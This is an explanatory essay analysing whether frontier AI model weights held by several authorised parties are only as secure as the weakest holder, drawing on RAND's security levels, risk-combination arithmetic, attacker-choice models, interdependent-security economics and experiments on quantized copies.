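# Are shared frontier model weights only as secure as their weakest authorized holder?

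## The claim, and who holds copies of frontier weights

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out more or less random, and the developer adjusts them during training on huge quantities of text until the arithmetic produces useful answers. Most of what makes one model more capable than another is stored in the weights. For a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, they fill terabytes of storage.

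Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep the weights of their strongest models closed and sell access to the models. But closed models also run outside their developers' own systems. Cloud companies run them for their customers, a US nuclear weapons laboratory has run one on its supercomputer, and businesses can run one on servers they have bought. A common claim is that weights shared this way are only as safe as the least secure party that has them. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what each party actually has.

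### What a copy gives its holder

Ordinary users of a closed model never have access to its weights. They send requests through an app or a programming interface (API), and the operator's computers run the model and return text. The operator can log or refuse requests, limit their number, or close accounts. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power is not subject to these controls. They can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to stop refusing requests, without anyone else knowing.

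*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US policy research organisation RAND, explains why weights are such an attractive target. Building a model from scratch takes data, algorithms and computing power, and RAND cited estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, meaning how the weights fit together, and computing power to run the model. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That price understates the thief's costs a little, since somebody has to own or rent machines large enough to load the whole model, but running a stolen model still costs vastly less than training one.

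The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. A company can disable a stolen password by changing it, but a developer has no equivalent for stolen weights, because its controls are in the service around the model and the weights run without it. The thief can also duplicate the file exactly and easily, so seizing one copy does not ensure that no others remain. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly. RAND added that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

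An authorized holder is any party that, with the developer's consent, stores a copy of the weights or controls machines that process them. A usable copy is one that would let a thief run the model or something close to it. A compromise occurs when an unauthorized party obtains a usable copy.

### Who the holders are, and what they have

A party can hold weights in different ways. It may store them as an encrypted file, which is useless without the key. If it also runs the model, the weights normally sit decrypted in processor memory, where someone with high enough privileges on the machine can read them. It may also have physical control of the machine, so its staff can open the case, attach equipment or swap a part even if none of them has a login. Confidential computing is meant to let a party operate the machine without gaining access to the weights. It runs software in hardware-protected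 memory that the operator should not be able to read.

Cloud companies that serve a model to their own customers usually have the most control over their copies. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Anthropic's Claude models through a service named Bedrock. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, AWS manages the machines and Anthropic's staff have no access to them. According to AWS's *Data protection*, each model provider has one deployment account in every region where Bedrock operates (a region is a group of data centres in one part of the world). AWS owns and runs these accounts, and the providers cannot enter them or see the logs. After a provider delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the provider's software for running and training the model in the accounts. AWS therefore controls the storage, the running software and the building.

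It is less clear how many places have the weights, because a model's availability in a region does not show that its weights are there. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, concluded that Anthropic had shipped weights to many data centres at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka based this on Claude's availability across many AWS and Google Cloud regions and its new availability on Microsoft's Foundry service. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models.) But of the 27 regions in Anthropic's current table for one Bedrock endpoint, only seven, including Northern Virginia, Ireland and Tokyo, support direct routing to that single region. In ten others the only option is a global endpoint, which may send the request to any available region.

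We can safely infer that the weights of at least some models are in those seven regions, since a machine cannot run a model without its weights. AWS may also keep weights in the other twenty to share the global load, or those regions may only forward requests. The deployment accounts do not settle the question, because AWS describes copying "software" and does not mention weights by name. Anthropic's table is newer than Habryka's post, so it is evidence against his method of inference but does not show that he was wrong about 2025. His argument also does not need many sites, since one badly protected site would be enough.

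The phrase "zero operator access", which recurs in these documents, is similarly easy to misread. Anthropic uses it to mean that Anthropic's staff cannot reach the Bedrock machines. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, which covers the newer Bedrock inference engine, uses it to mean that AWS's operators have no technical means of reaching customer data. Neither is a promise that AWS's operators cannot reach the weights, though a design that keeps them from customer data might well keep them from the weights too.

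A cloud company that sells access to a model does not always operate it. AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS, for which it says it provides only login, access control and billing while Anthropic runs the service. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* likewise places the data outside AWS's boundary in this product and inside it on Bedrock.

When a developer leases a data centre, it may bring its own servers or rent those too. In either case the owner's staff control the doors, the power and the cabling, though they may have no legitimate way to read what is on the machines. A similar arrangement exists at Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company. According to *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026), a press release in StorageNewsletter, governments and businesses can run Google's Gemini models on their own infrastructure inside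 Cirrascale's data centres. Google, the customer and the owner of the site then each have some control over one copy. Because the press release is an advertisement, it is evidence of which parties are involved and where, but hardly of how well any of them guards the machines.

Google Cloud also offers Gemini on hardware that customers buy, from a single server to hundreds of racks, either connected to the internet or air-gapped (cut off from outside networks). RAND treated a separate organisation running the model independently as its own environment, alongside training, research, the developer's internal use and the public interface. The customer has the encrypted file and the machine, but Google seems to intend that the customer never has readable weights. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, which covers the connected version, includes instructions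 for protecting weights in use with confidential computing and remote attestation, a signed proof from the hardware of which software it is running.

Government installations that look similar from the outside can differ a great deal in practice. OpenAI reports that it has deployed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, as a shared resource for the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) named the model as o3. NNSA (2025), the agency in charge of those laboratories, announced that the models run on Venado's own processors and that the machine had moved to a classified network earlier that year. That the weights are on the machine is therefore an inference, but a strong one. Los Alamos may well guard its machines more strictly than OpenAI does, so it would be odd to call it the weak link just because it is an outsider.

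Outside testers are the group most easily miscounted as holders of weights. Developers let independent organisations examine models for dangerous abilities and security flaws. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, sorts the access these testers receive. With black-box access, testers send queries and see the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access extends to the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. Only white-box testers might hold copies of the weights, and that depends on whether the weights leave the developer's machines or the testers work on them in place. The paper reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, but this figure doesn't show how many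 copies testers held. It puts model theft first among the seven categories of risk it associates with testers.

### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND's 2024 report also supplied much of the vocabulary for describing how well a holder guards its copy. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to their people, time, money and existing access. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection a system needs against the attacker class of the same number. RAND still uses the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect the know-how behind models, reproduced the attacker classes unchanged.

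| Class | Upper edge of the class | Examples | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers working opportunistically | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
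| OC4 | 100 people of varied professions, a year, $10 million, state infrastructure | Standard operations of leading state agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The definitions are weaker than the numbering suggests. A system at SL2 can "likely thwart" most professional opportunistic efforts, and one at SL5 "could plausibly" claim to stop most top-priority state operations, which RAND thought nobody could achieve in 2024. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the measures needed for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5.

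Security ratings can also go out of date, and RAND expected its benchmarks to need correction. In mid-2024 it judged confidential computing not yet ready for production use, but Google now documents its use for Gemini on customers' premises. RAND's scale measures attackers in people, months and dollars, and better tools let the same ten people do more, so a system that deserved an SL3 rating in 2024 may not deserve one now.

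In its list of urgent priorities, RAND advised developers to centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems, and to reduce the number of people with authorized access. It thought most of the priorities were feasible within about a year. Centralizing copies is part of SL2, near the bottom of RAND's security scale, because many other controls depend on it. Monitoring, for example, requires knowing where every copy is. Experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access. Some wanted it in the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

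Sharing weights with clouds, governments and customers makes it harder to follow the advice to keep copies on a few closely monitored systems, though it doesn't necessarily violate it. A cloud company might keep its copies that way, but it would do the monitoring instead of the developer. Anthropic's staff cannot enter the Bedrock accounts, for example, so AWS is responsible for monitoring them.

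### Three versions of the claim

Discussions tend to run together three claims that can come apart.

Habryka's post opens by claiming that an AI company's weight security is "at most as good as its compute providers' security". He had the big cloud companies in mind, and used the premise to argue that Anthropic was probably breaking its own commitments, which Anthropic's staff disputed. If the claim is extended to every authorized holder, shared weights are at most as secure as the weakest holder. The everyday phrase "only as secure as" is a stronger claim, that the weights are exactly as secure as the weakest holder.

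RAND supports the claim by arguing that distinct kinds of attack can be independent paths to the weights, so an otherwise comprehensive defence does not help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. The argument depends heavily on what counts as a copy. If the least careful holder has only an encrypted file, or a degraded or outdated version of the model, a break-in there may yield little that a thief can use. A defender of the claim can reply that such a holder is not really the weakest. That saves the claim, but "weakest" then just means "easiest to steal a usable copy from", and we can no longer identify that holder by its general standard of security.

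According to the accumulation claim, every added holder adds risk, including the careful ones. If that is right, a developer that already shares weights with one careless partner takes on more risk by adding a second, more careful one. A developer who believed only that the weakest holder sets a ceiling on security might miss this. The size of the added risk depends on the holder, and for a well-guarded one it may well be hardly worth worrying about.

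The tier claim is that a developer's security tier no longer shows outsiders how well its weights are protected once other parties hold them. A tier is the level of protection a developer says it meets, such as a RAND level or Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which covers theft by most attackers, with named exclusions. There is some reason to doubt the claim, because RAND assigns levels to systems rather than companies, and its SL3 benchmark requires supply-chain security commensurate with the organisation's own. A developer who applied the scale in full would therefore already have counted its partners. The claim is strongest where a developer rates only its own premises, or where outsiders cannot tell whether it included its partners.

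## Theory: how theft risk combines across holders, and which holder an attacker picks

Suppose a developer and four other parties hold copies of the same model, and each has some chance of having a usable copy stolen in a given year. A thief needs only one copy, so the overall risk is the chance that at least one of the five loses one. That chance is never lower than the weakest holder's own risk, and usually higher.

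### Adding up the risks

It is easiest to start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. If p1 is the chance that the first holder loses a copy, that holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p1, the next with probability 1 − p2, and so on. If the holders are independent, meaning that news of a theft at one would tell us nothing about the others, we can multiply these figures to get the chance that everyone gets through. Whatever is left is the chance that at least one holder loses a copy:

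1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)

Suppose the developer has a yearly theft risk of 1%, two cloud companies 1% each, a government laboratory 0.5% and a business customer 8%. These numbers are invented for illustration. The chance that all five avoid a theft that year is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.92, or about 0.888, so the chance of at least one theft is about 11.2%.

If the holders are not independent, the formula fails, but the total for the five holders must still lie between 8% and 11.5%. The lower limit is the customer's risk, the largest of the five, because somebody loses a copy in every year that the customer does. The total is 8% if the others lose copies only in those years. The upper limit is the sum of the five risks, because the sum counts every year with a theft at least once. The total is 11.5% if no two holders ever lose copies in the same year.

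Habryka's "at most as good as" expresses this lower limit. The everyday phrase "only as secure as" equates the actual risk with the limit, which is a known mistake in engineering. A textbook on the website Technocrazed retells a story from Bazovsky, a writer on reliability, about a design team. The team correctly started from the principle that a system can be no more reliable than its least reliable component, but then assumed that the system would be exactly that reliable. This was too optimistic, because stronger components sometimes failed while the weakest one survived. The engineers then concluded that the system's reliability was the average of its components', which is even more optimistic.

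The gap between the weakest holder and the total grows with the number of holders. Here are the same five holders, with and without nine more at 1% each:

| Holders | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, customer at 8% | 11.2% | 8% | 11.5% |
| Five, customer cut to 1% | 4.4% | 1% | 4.5% |
| Fourteen, customer at 8% | 18.9% | 8% | 20.5% |
| Fourteen, customer cut to 1% | 12.7% | 1% | 13.5% |

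With five holders, fixing the lax customer's security removes more than half of the theft risk. With fourteen, it helps much less. Fourteen careful holders (12.7%) are riskier than the original five with the lax customer included (11.2%), at least if the holders' risks are independent.

The formula also shows why the weakest holder deserves attention first. Cutting one percentage point of risk lowers the five-holder total by almost the same amount at any holder, about 0.97 points at the customer and 0.90 at a cloud company. But the customer has more risk to cut, and the first improvements at a badly guarded site are probably the cheapest.

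Some security researchers reject the weakest-link picture, but their objection holds for the defences at a single site, not for separate holders. *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, an essay on a Dutch university's website, argues that properly designed secure systems are never chains. Their designers over-engineer them, as they do planes and bridges, so that one failure does not bring down the whole. If a thief has to get past three independent defences at one site, each of which fails one time in five, the thief gets through only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% for one defence alone. A thief who robs the customer, however, never has to get past the cloud company's defences.

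The same arithmetic applies to the people inside each holder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, observes that training a large language model takes many teams, so many people have access to the weights. As the first line of defence, it recommends "least privilege", giving access only to those who need it and only for as long as they need it. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of stealing a copy or being tricked into giving one away. A hundred such people create a risk of about 1% a year, and a thousand create a risk of 9.5%, which is more than the careless customer's 8%, so the developer itself could easily be the weakest holder.

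### Shared causes and spare copies

Theft risks at different holders of frontier weights are unlikely to be independent, though assuming so is convenient. Several holders may run the same software on the same make of chip, so one flaw exposes them all. The developer may deliver weights to every site through one system, so one set of stolen credentials gives access to several sites. An attacker may also try the holders in turn and learn from each failure.

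Shared causes can lower the total risk. Suppose the developer, the two cloud companies and the laboratory keep the risks assumed above, but all of that risk comes from a single flaw in a chip they all use. They then lose copies in the same years, so together they count as one holder at 1%, and the five-holder total falls from 11.2% to 8.9%. For the fourteen careful holders, the total is 12.7% if they share no causes and 1% if they share all of them.

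In practice, a shared weakness usually raises the individual risks as well, so holding them fixed is misleading. It is simpler to treat each shared cause as another holder. Suppose the five risks cover only what can go wrong locally, and there is also a 2% chance per year that a thief steals delivery credentials that open every site. The total rises to 13.0%, as it would if a sixth holder with a 2% risk had joined. The shared cause counts only once however many sites it opens, while each new holder adds its own local risk.

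Much of the disagreement over whether careful holders add risk is about whether they face the same dangers as the developer. If a cloud company's main danger is a flaw in processors that the developer also uses, giving the company a copy of the weights adds little to the developer's existing risk. But if the main danger comes from the company's own staff and buildings, almost all of its risk adds to the total.

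Theft risk rises when attackers learn from failed attempts. Someone who breaks into a cloud company's network without reaching the weights, but learns how the developer's software is laid out, can rob the next holder more easily, even though that holder's security hasn't changed. If the only threat is a group that can mount just one serious operation per year, two holders almost never lose copies in the same year, so the total risk is close to the sum of the holders' individual risks.

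Spare copies improve availability but can never improve secrecy. Engineers who run a service on several machines want the machines to fail independently, because if each of three machines works 99% of the time, at least one is then working 99.9999% of the time. But if each has an independent 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 3%.

Yin, Venkataramani and colleagues describe this trade-off in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Confidentiality* for services such as online banking, where several replicas of a program answer each request and outvote any that misbehave. Designers run different software on each replica so that one bug won't stop them all, but this also raises the chance that at least one replica has a bug a hacker can exploit, which is enough to steal the data.

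Yin and colleagues propose keeping the replicas and controlling what can leave them. The replicas can reach the outside world only through a "privacy firewall", which passes on a reply only when enough replicas have produced the same one. The firewall is a chain of machines, one longer than the number that might be faulty, so every reply passes through at least one that works correctly. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a hacked machine might still leak information by delaying its replies in a pattern, though stealing terabytes this way would be very slow. A similar filter might suit a company that serves a model, since it needs to send out text but not weights, but it would not stop an employee who can open the machine.

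Encryption also makes spare copies safer, but the key then needs protecting. Notes from MIT's *6.033--Computer System Engineering* describe a table of passwords encrypted under one master key. Staff can make as many backups of the table as they like, but the master key must be both secret and always available, so several people have to know it. The notes call the number of such people "a pure trade-off between rate of leakage and probability of failure". Similarly, a party that holds only encrypted weights adds little to the total theft risk, while a party that also has the key counts as a full holder.

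### Which holder an attacker picks

So far each holder's risk has been a fixed number, like the chance of a flood. But thieves choose their targets, and we can model the choice by assuming that an attacker goes wherever the expected gain is highest. The expected gain is the chance of success, times the value of the copy at that holder, minus the cost of the attempt. Again with invented numbers, in arbitrary units:

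| Holder | Chance of success | Value of its copy | Cost of the attempt | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.05 | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Cloud company | 0.05 | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| Customer | 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

The customer's copy is worth a tenth as much as the others, perhaps because it is an older or degraded version, but the attacker still picks the customer. Experiments are needed to measure how much value such copies lose. If the value of the customer's copy falls to 7.5, the expected gain is 0.4 × 7.5 − 1 = 2, the same as at the cloud company. Below 7.5 the attacker prefers the cloud company, even though the chance of success there is only one-eighth as high. Below 2.5 the expected gain from attacking the customer is negative. If the customer held the full model, the expected gain would be 39, far more than at any other holder.

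The holder with the weakest defences is therefore not always the most at risk. In these examples, whether it is the most at risk depends mostly on what its copy is worth.

The customer could also improve its defences. If the attacker's chance of success there falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the attacker becomes indifferent between the customer and the cloud company, so a modest improvement is enough to send the attacker elsewhere. That could leave the developer worse off. At 0.3, the expected value of the theft is 3 at the customer and 5 at the cloud company. The cloud company's higher attack cost offsets this difference for the attacker, but the developer's expected loss rises if losing a copy costs it about what the copy is worth to the attacker.

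*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003), an economics paper about protection against risks that other people help to create, discusses a similar effect with burglars. If a burglar picks one of n identical houses at random, each has a 1/n chance of being burgled. When one owner installs an alarm and puts up a sign, the burglar avoids that house, and each other house's chance rises to 1/(n − 1). An alarm that burglars can't see does not divert them to the neighbours, and it may deter them from the whole area. A developer that publishes a high security tier is like the owner who puts up a sign, and some thieves may turn to a partner that has published nothing.

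The choice model also implies that adding a holder doesn't always add risk. In the example, an attacker who makes a single attempt, at the best target, succeeds 40% of the time, and more holders change that only if one of them becomes the new best target. An attacker who tries all three holders succeeds at least once about 46% of the time if the attempts are independent, and in that case each extra holder adds risk. A criminal group in RAND's OC3 class would probably have to choose one target, while a top-priority state operation in OC5 could try them all.

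The three columns leave out a lot, including the value of anything else an attacker could steal from the holder. A cloud company stores many other firms' data, so an intruder may have reasons to break in that have nothing to do with AI. If that data were worth 20, the expected gain from attacking the cloud company would be 0.05 × 120 − 3 = 3, the same as for the customer. The cloud company's size and importance would then make it a target despite its better security.

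The chance of getting caught also matters. *The Convenience Store Analogy* (Dr. Dobb's) compares how likely a bank and a convenience store are to be robbed. The bank has more money, but the store is easier to rob and probably easier to get away from. Criminals living in a country with a working police force should take the risk of capture seriously. A state agency working from its own territory has much less to fear, so it may well prefer the bank.

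Finally, the holder may want the weights for itself. A customer or government with physical control of the machine does not need to break in, and neither do its employees. The attempt then takes almost no effort and may well succeed, unless encryption and hardware protection make it harder. Such a holder's copy can be at risk even if no outside attacker would target it.

An attacker may also value a party for its access to a model, even if that party does not hold the weights. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) describes two incidents at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys, which gave access to a model's answers but not its weights, and used about $600,000 of free credits from a developer over three weeks. METR did not notice at once because it normally uses many credits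 and the key had no spending limit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems in an attempt to reach frontier models, so they evidently saw a tester as a possible route to them.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft research report, objects more generally to the assumption that attackers will find the weakest point. It notes that most internet users seem to come to no harm each year, which is hard to reconcile with a weakest-link analysis. Its explanation is that someone who attacks millions of people at once has to make a profit on average. A dog's name may occasionally open its owner's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs much more than it would earn.

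Frontier weights are different because they have few holders, and a single copy could justify months of work attacking one of them. The objection may still hold for a careless customer with an old copy, who could go unharmed for years. The criminals who could easily break in may be attacking thousands of companies at once, without knowing that one of them has a model worth stealing.

### When the holder does not bear the loss

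How well a partner guards its copy depends partly on what it stands to lose. The economics of this grew out of the study of public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed. In a 1983 article, Jack Hirshleifer challenged the usual assumption that the amount of a public good is the sum of people's contributions, and named the "weakest-link" case. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), which corrects a diagram in that article, gives the rule for this case as X = min xi, meaning that everyone gets an amount equal to the smallest contribution.

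Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems and illustrated it with a city's defences. Reliability depends on total effort if the strength of a wall comes from the combined work of all its builders, on the weakest link if the wall is only as good as its lowest point, and on the best shot if there are several walls and only the highest one matters.

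In Varian's model, each party chooses an effort level x, which costs it c per unit, and receives a benefit v if the system holds. The chance P that the system holds rises with effort, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. A party working alone adds effort until vP′(x) = c, where one more unit would cost as much as it adds in expected benefit. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody benefits from making more effort than the least careful party, so the outcome depends on the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost.

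Suppose the chance of theft is e^(−x), where x is effort, each unit of effort costs 1, and a theft would cost the developer 100 and its customer 5. Working alone, the developer would reduce the risk to 1/100, or 1%, and the customer would reduce it to 1/5, or 20%. Under the weakest-link rule, both stop at 20%. A single owner of both would lose 105 in a theft and pay 2 to raise effort by one unit at both, so it would reduce the risk to 2/105, or 1.9%.

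A developer is unlikely to abandon its own defences because of one careless customer. The weakest-link rule only approximates the formula for combining risks, and under the full formula the developer's effort still protects its own copies. In the same example, using the full formula, the developer lets its own risk rise only from 1% to about 1.25%, while the customer's stays at about 20%, for a total of about 21%. So under the more realistic formula, holders with little at stake should still underinvest, but the others mostly shouldn't lower their security to match.

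In the weakest-link model, any equal level of effort, from zero up to the customer's preferred level, is stable because neither party gains by changing its effort alone. Varian follows Hirshleifer in treating the best of these levels as the likely result. It is the only possible result if one party moves first and the other sees its choice. A developer that states its requirements before handing over any weights therefore gets the best outcome that the customer's own interest allows.

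In Varian's model, the number of holders matters only if they differ. Identical holders choose the efficient amount of effort however many there are. When holders vary, reliability depends on the worst one, and a larger group is more likely to include a very bad one. If one potential partner in ten is lax, a developer that picks partners at random has a 41% chance of including at least one lax partner among five, and a 77% chance among fourteen.

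People in experiments behave roughly as the theory predicts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding (relying on other people's contributions) under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and their results strongly confirmed this. This makes sense because no one else can make up for a person who shirks under the weakest-link rule. The result is reassuring mainly about partners who care whether the weights stay secret.

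Holders probably have very unequal stakes in preventing theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft could imperil a developer's business and erase years of a country's technological advantage. Almost all of this harm would fall on the developer and the public. A cloud company whose copy was stolen would lose some of its reputation and perhaps a valuable supplier, but a company that had only bought a server with a model on it might lose very little.

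In a *weakest-link* game, an attacker exploits one party's lapse to harm everybody. *Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents* (2011) describes games in which the attacker harms only the least protected party, so each party has a selfish reason to be a little better protected than its neighbours. Someone stealing model weights may well go to the least protected holder too, but the harm falls largely on someone else, so holders mostly lack that selfish reason.

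Kunreuther and Heal reach a related result with a different model. In their main example, airlines decide whether to screen the bags they check in, but unscreened bags can also arrive from other airlines. Suppose there are two airlines, a disaster costs 1,000, and screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of causing a disaster on its own plane, and an unscreened bag from the other airline has a 10% chance of causing one. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200, so it is worth the money. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only 180, less than it costs, because the plane might blow up anyway. It is therefore stable for both airlines to screen, and also for neither to.

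The incentive to buy protection can get much weaker in a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same probabilities and loss, the most an owner would pay for protection when nobody else has it falls from 180 with two computers to 131 with five and 77 with ten, and it approaches zero as the network grows. Kunreuther and Heal's explanation is that a bomb can destroy only one plane, while a virus can damage any number of computers. Weight theft is more like the virus, since a theft from one holder ruins the secrecy of every other copy.

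*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the analysis to parties that differ from one another and to events that can happen only once. The theft of a model's weights is close to such an event, because a second theft adds much less harm than the first. A holder who expects the weights to leak from somewhere else anyway has less reason to spend money on preventing its own leak.

These models describe parties that are already connected, but a developer decides who gets a copy of the weights, which gives it more power than the airlines had. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require screening, and that its members could refuse bags from any airline that didn't comply. A developer can refuse to deliver the weights to a partner that fails an inspection, though it may be reluctant to turn away a paying customer.

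Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, also examine how to get a whole group to invest. They show that the smallest set of parties whose investment would persuade everyone else to invest is also the cheapest set to win over. This is unlikely to help with a customer that has nothing to lose, because it has no reason to invest however many others do.

Making holders pay for thefts would give them such a reason, but its effect depends on the liability rule. Varian shows that under the weakest-link rule, strict liability, where one party pays for the failure whatever care it took, does not generally produce the best level of effort. The party that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful, yet the system needs care from both. A negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and a party pays only if it fell below that standard, does better. In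 a contract for model weights, this would mean specifying the security measures the partner must take and making it liable for a theft if it neglected them.

Someone would still have to trace the stolen copy to its source. Kunreuther and Heal note that after the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, forensic experts needed many months to work out which bag had held the bomb and where it had come from. Copies of the same weights are identical unless the developer marks them, so investigators may be unable to tell which holder lost the stolen file. In that case, a careless partner can reasonably expect never to be held responsible.

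### What nobody has measured

None of the probabilities above comes from data, because nobody has measured how often holders lose weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025, which evidently leaves out the leaks RAND had counted. A short clean record can't show that the risks are tiny. Suppose there had been 25 holders for three years. If each had a 4% chance of losing a copy every year, independently, there would be about a 5% chance of no thefts. At 1%, the chance would be 47%. This also assumes that every theft becomes public, when a competent thief would want to keep it secret.

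Analysts who need such probabilities tend to rely on judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) contains a prompt that asks for the most plausible success rate of a given kind of attacker at one step of an attack, assuming the attacker has help from an AI system. It also asks for a minimum, a maximum and a rationale. This is a sensible way to make assumptions explicit, and it lets others dispute each step separately. But the numbers are still estimates, and combining many of them can make the total look more precise than it is.

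The attacker's side of the calculation is even harder to estimate. The cost of an attempt depends on skills and tools that attackers keep secret. The value of a successful theft depends on the attacker, since a criminal group that wants to sell access to a model and a state that wants to study how the model works would value the same file very differently. The customer with the old copy could be the best target for the criminals while the state targets the cloud company, so there may be no single weakest holder.

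## Experiments on compressed, quantized and partial copies

An attacker may pass over a careless customer if the customer's copy of the model is poor enough. In the invented example, the customer stopped being the best target once its copy was worth less than 7.5% of the full model. Experiments on small and incomplete copies give some idea of whether real copies ever lose that much value.

### Fewer bits per weight

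Developers have traditionally stored each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization reduces this, usually to 8 or 4 bits. A model with 1 trillion weights (also called parameters) takes about 2 TB at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. Many holders probably have quantized copies for ordinary business reasons, because a smaller model fits on fewer chips and is cheaper to run.

Four bits allow only 16 values, too few to cover the range of weights in a large model unless the software uses different scales for different groups of weights. In the format that *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) describes, every 32 neighbouring weights share a scaling factor. The software divides the weights by this factor, rounds each result to one of a few allowed values between −6 and 6, and multiplies by the factor when it needs the weights. If the factor is 0.01, a weight of 0.023 becomes 2.3, rounds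 to 2 and comes back as 0.020. A thief cannot recover the lost digits from the copy. The number of weights that share a factor also matters. When *Calibration and Transformation-Free Weight-Only LLMs Quantization via Dynamic Grouping* (2025) used a single factor for a whole weight matrix, every method it compared failed badly at 4 bits.

With a sensible method, the loss is usually negligible at 8 bits and modest at 4 bits. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The model averaged 78.9% on four standard tests at 16 bits and between 78.5% and 78.7% in four 8-bit versions. Seven 4-bit versions, which rounded the model's intermediate results as well as its weights, scored between 74.0% and 75.6%, or about 94–96% of the original score. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical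 Benchmarks* (2026) found the same pattern in five models on four medical tests, though it called the 4-bit losses substantial and noted that they varied by model.

*Towards Green AI* (2026) found that 7-billion-parameter models withstood 4-bit storage better than a smaller one, and suggested that the larger models have more redundancy to absorb the rounding errors. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger still, so they may lose less than these tests suggest, but the difference in size is too big to be sure.

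Some quantized copies perform much worse than the original. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) mostly found losses of 1–4%, but one 4-bit model lost 14% on a test of recognising toxic text and one 8-bit model lost 17% on judging the sentiment of film reviews. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1's score fell only from 95.3% to 92.1% at 4 bits, while its memory use dropped from 148 GB to 54 GB. Yet the 8-bit version of the same model scored 65.1%, and the 8-bit version of a related model scored 11.2%, down from 94.8%. The 4-bit Llama did well with fewer bits, so the cause was presumably the quantization method or the software that ran it. These failures offer a developer little protection, because it is unlikely to send a paying customer a copy that doesn't work.

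Below 4 bits, accuracy losses grow quickly. *Any-Rate* (2026) tested a model with 3 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. Existing methods averaged 51–52% at 3 bits, while the paper's own method averaged 47% at 2.5 bits and 39% at 2 bits. The damage was very uneven. The model solved 35–41% of school mathematics problems at 3 bits, 25% at 2.5 bits and only 4% at 2 bits. Its score for picking the sensible ending to a passage fell only from about 68% to 59%. An average over easy tests can therefore hide the loss of the abilities a thief most wants.

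Some of the damage from quantization may be superficial. *Attestable Audits* (2025) found that most of a 2-bit model's drop in score on a general-knowledge exam came from answers whose format the marking software could not read. A thief might be able to fix this with a little more training.

### Models released in low precision

All these comparisons assume that a better copy exists somewhere, which may no longer be true for several of the strongest open-weight models. Their developers use quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding during training so that the model learns weights that still work after rounding.

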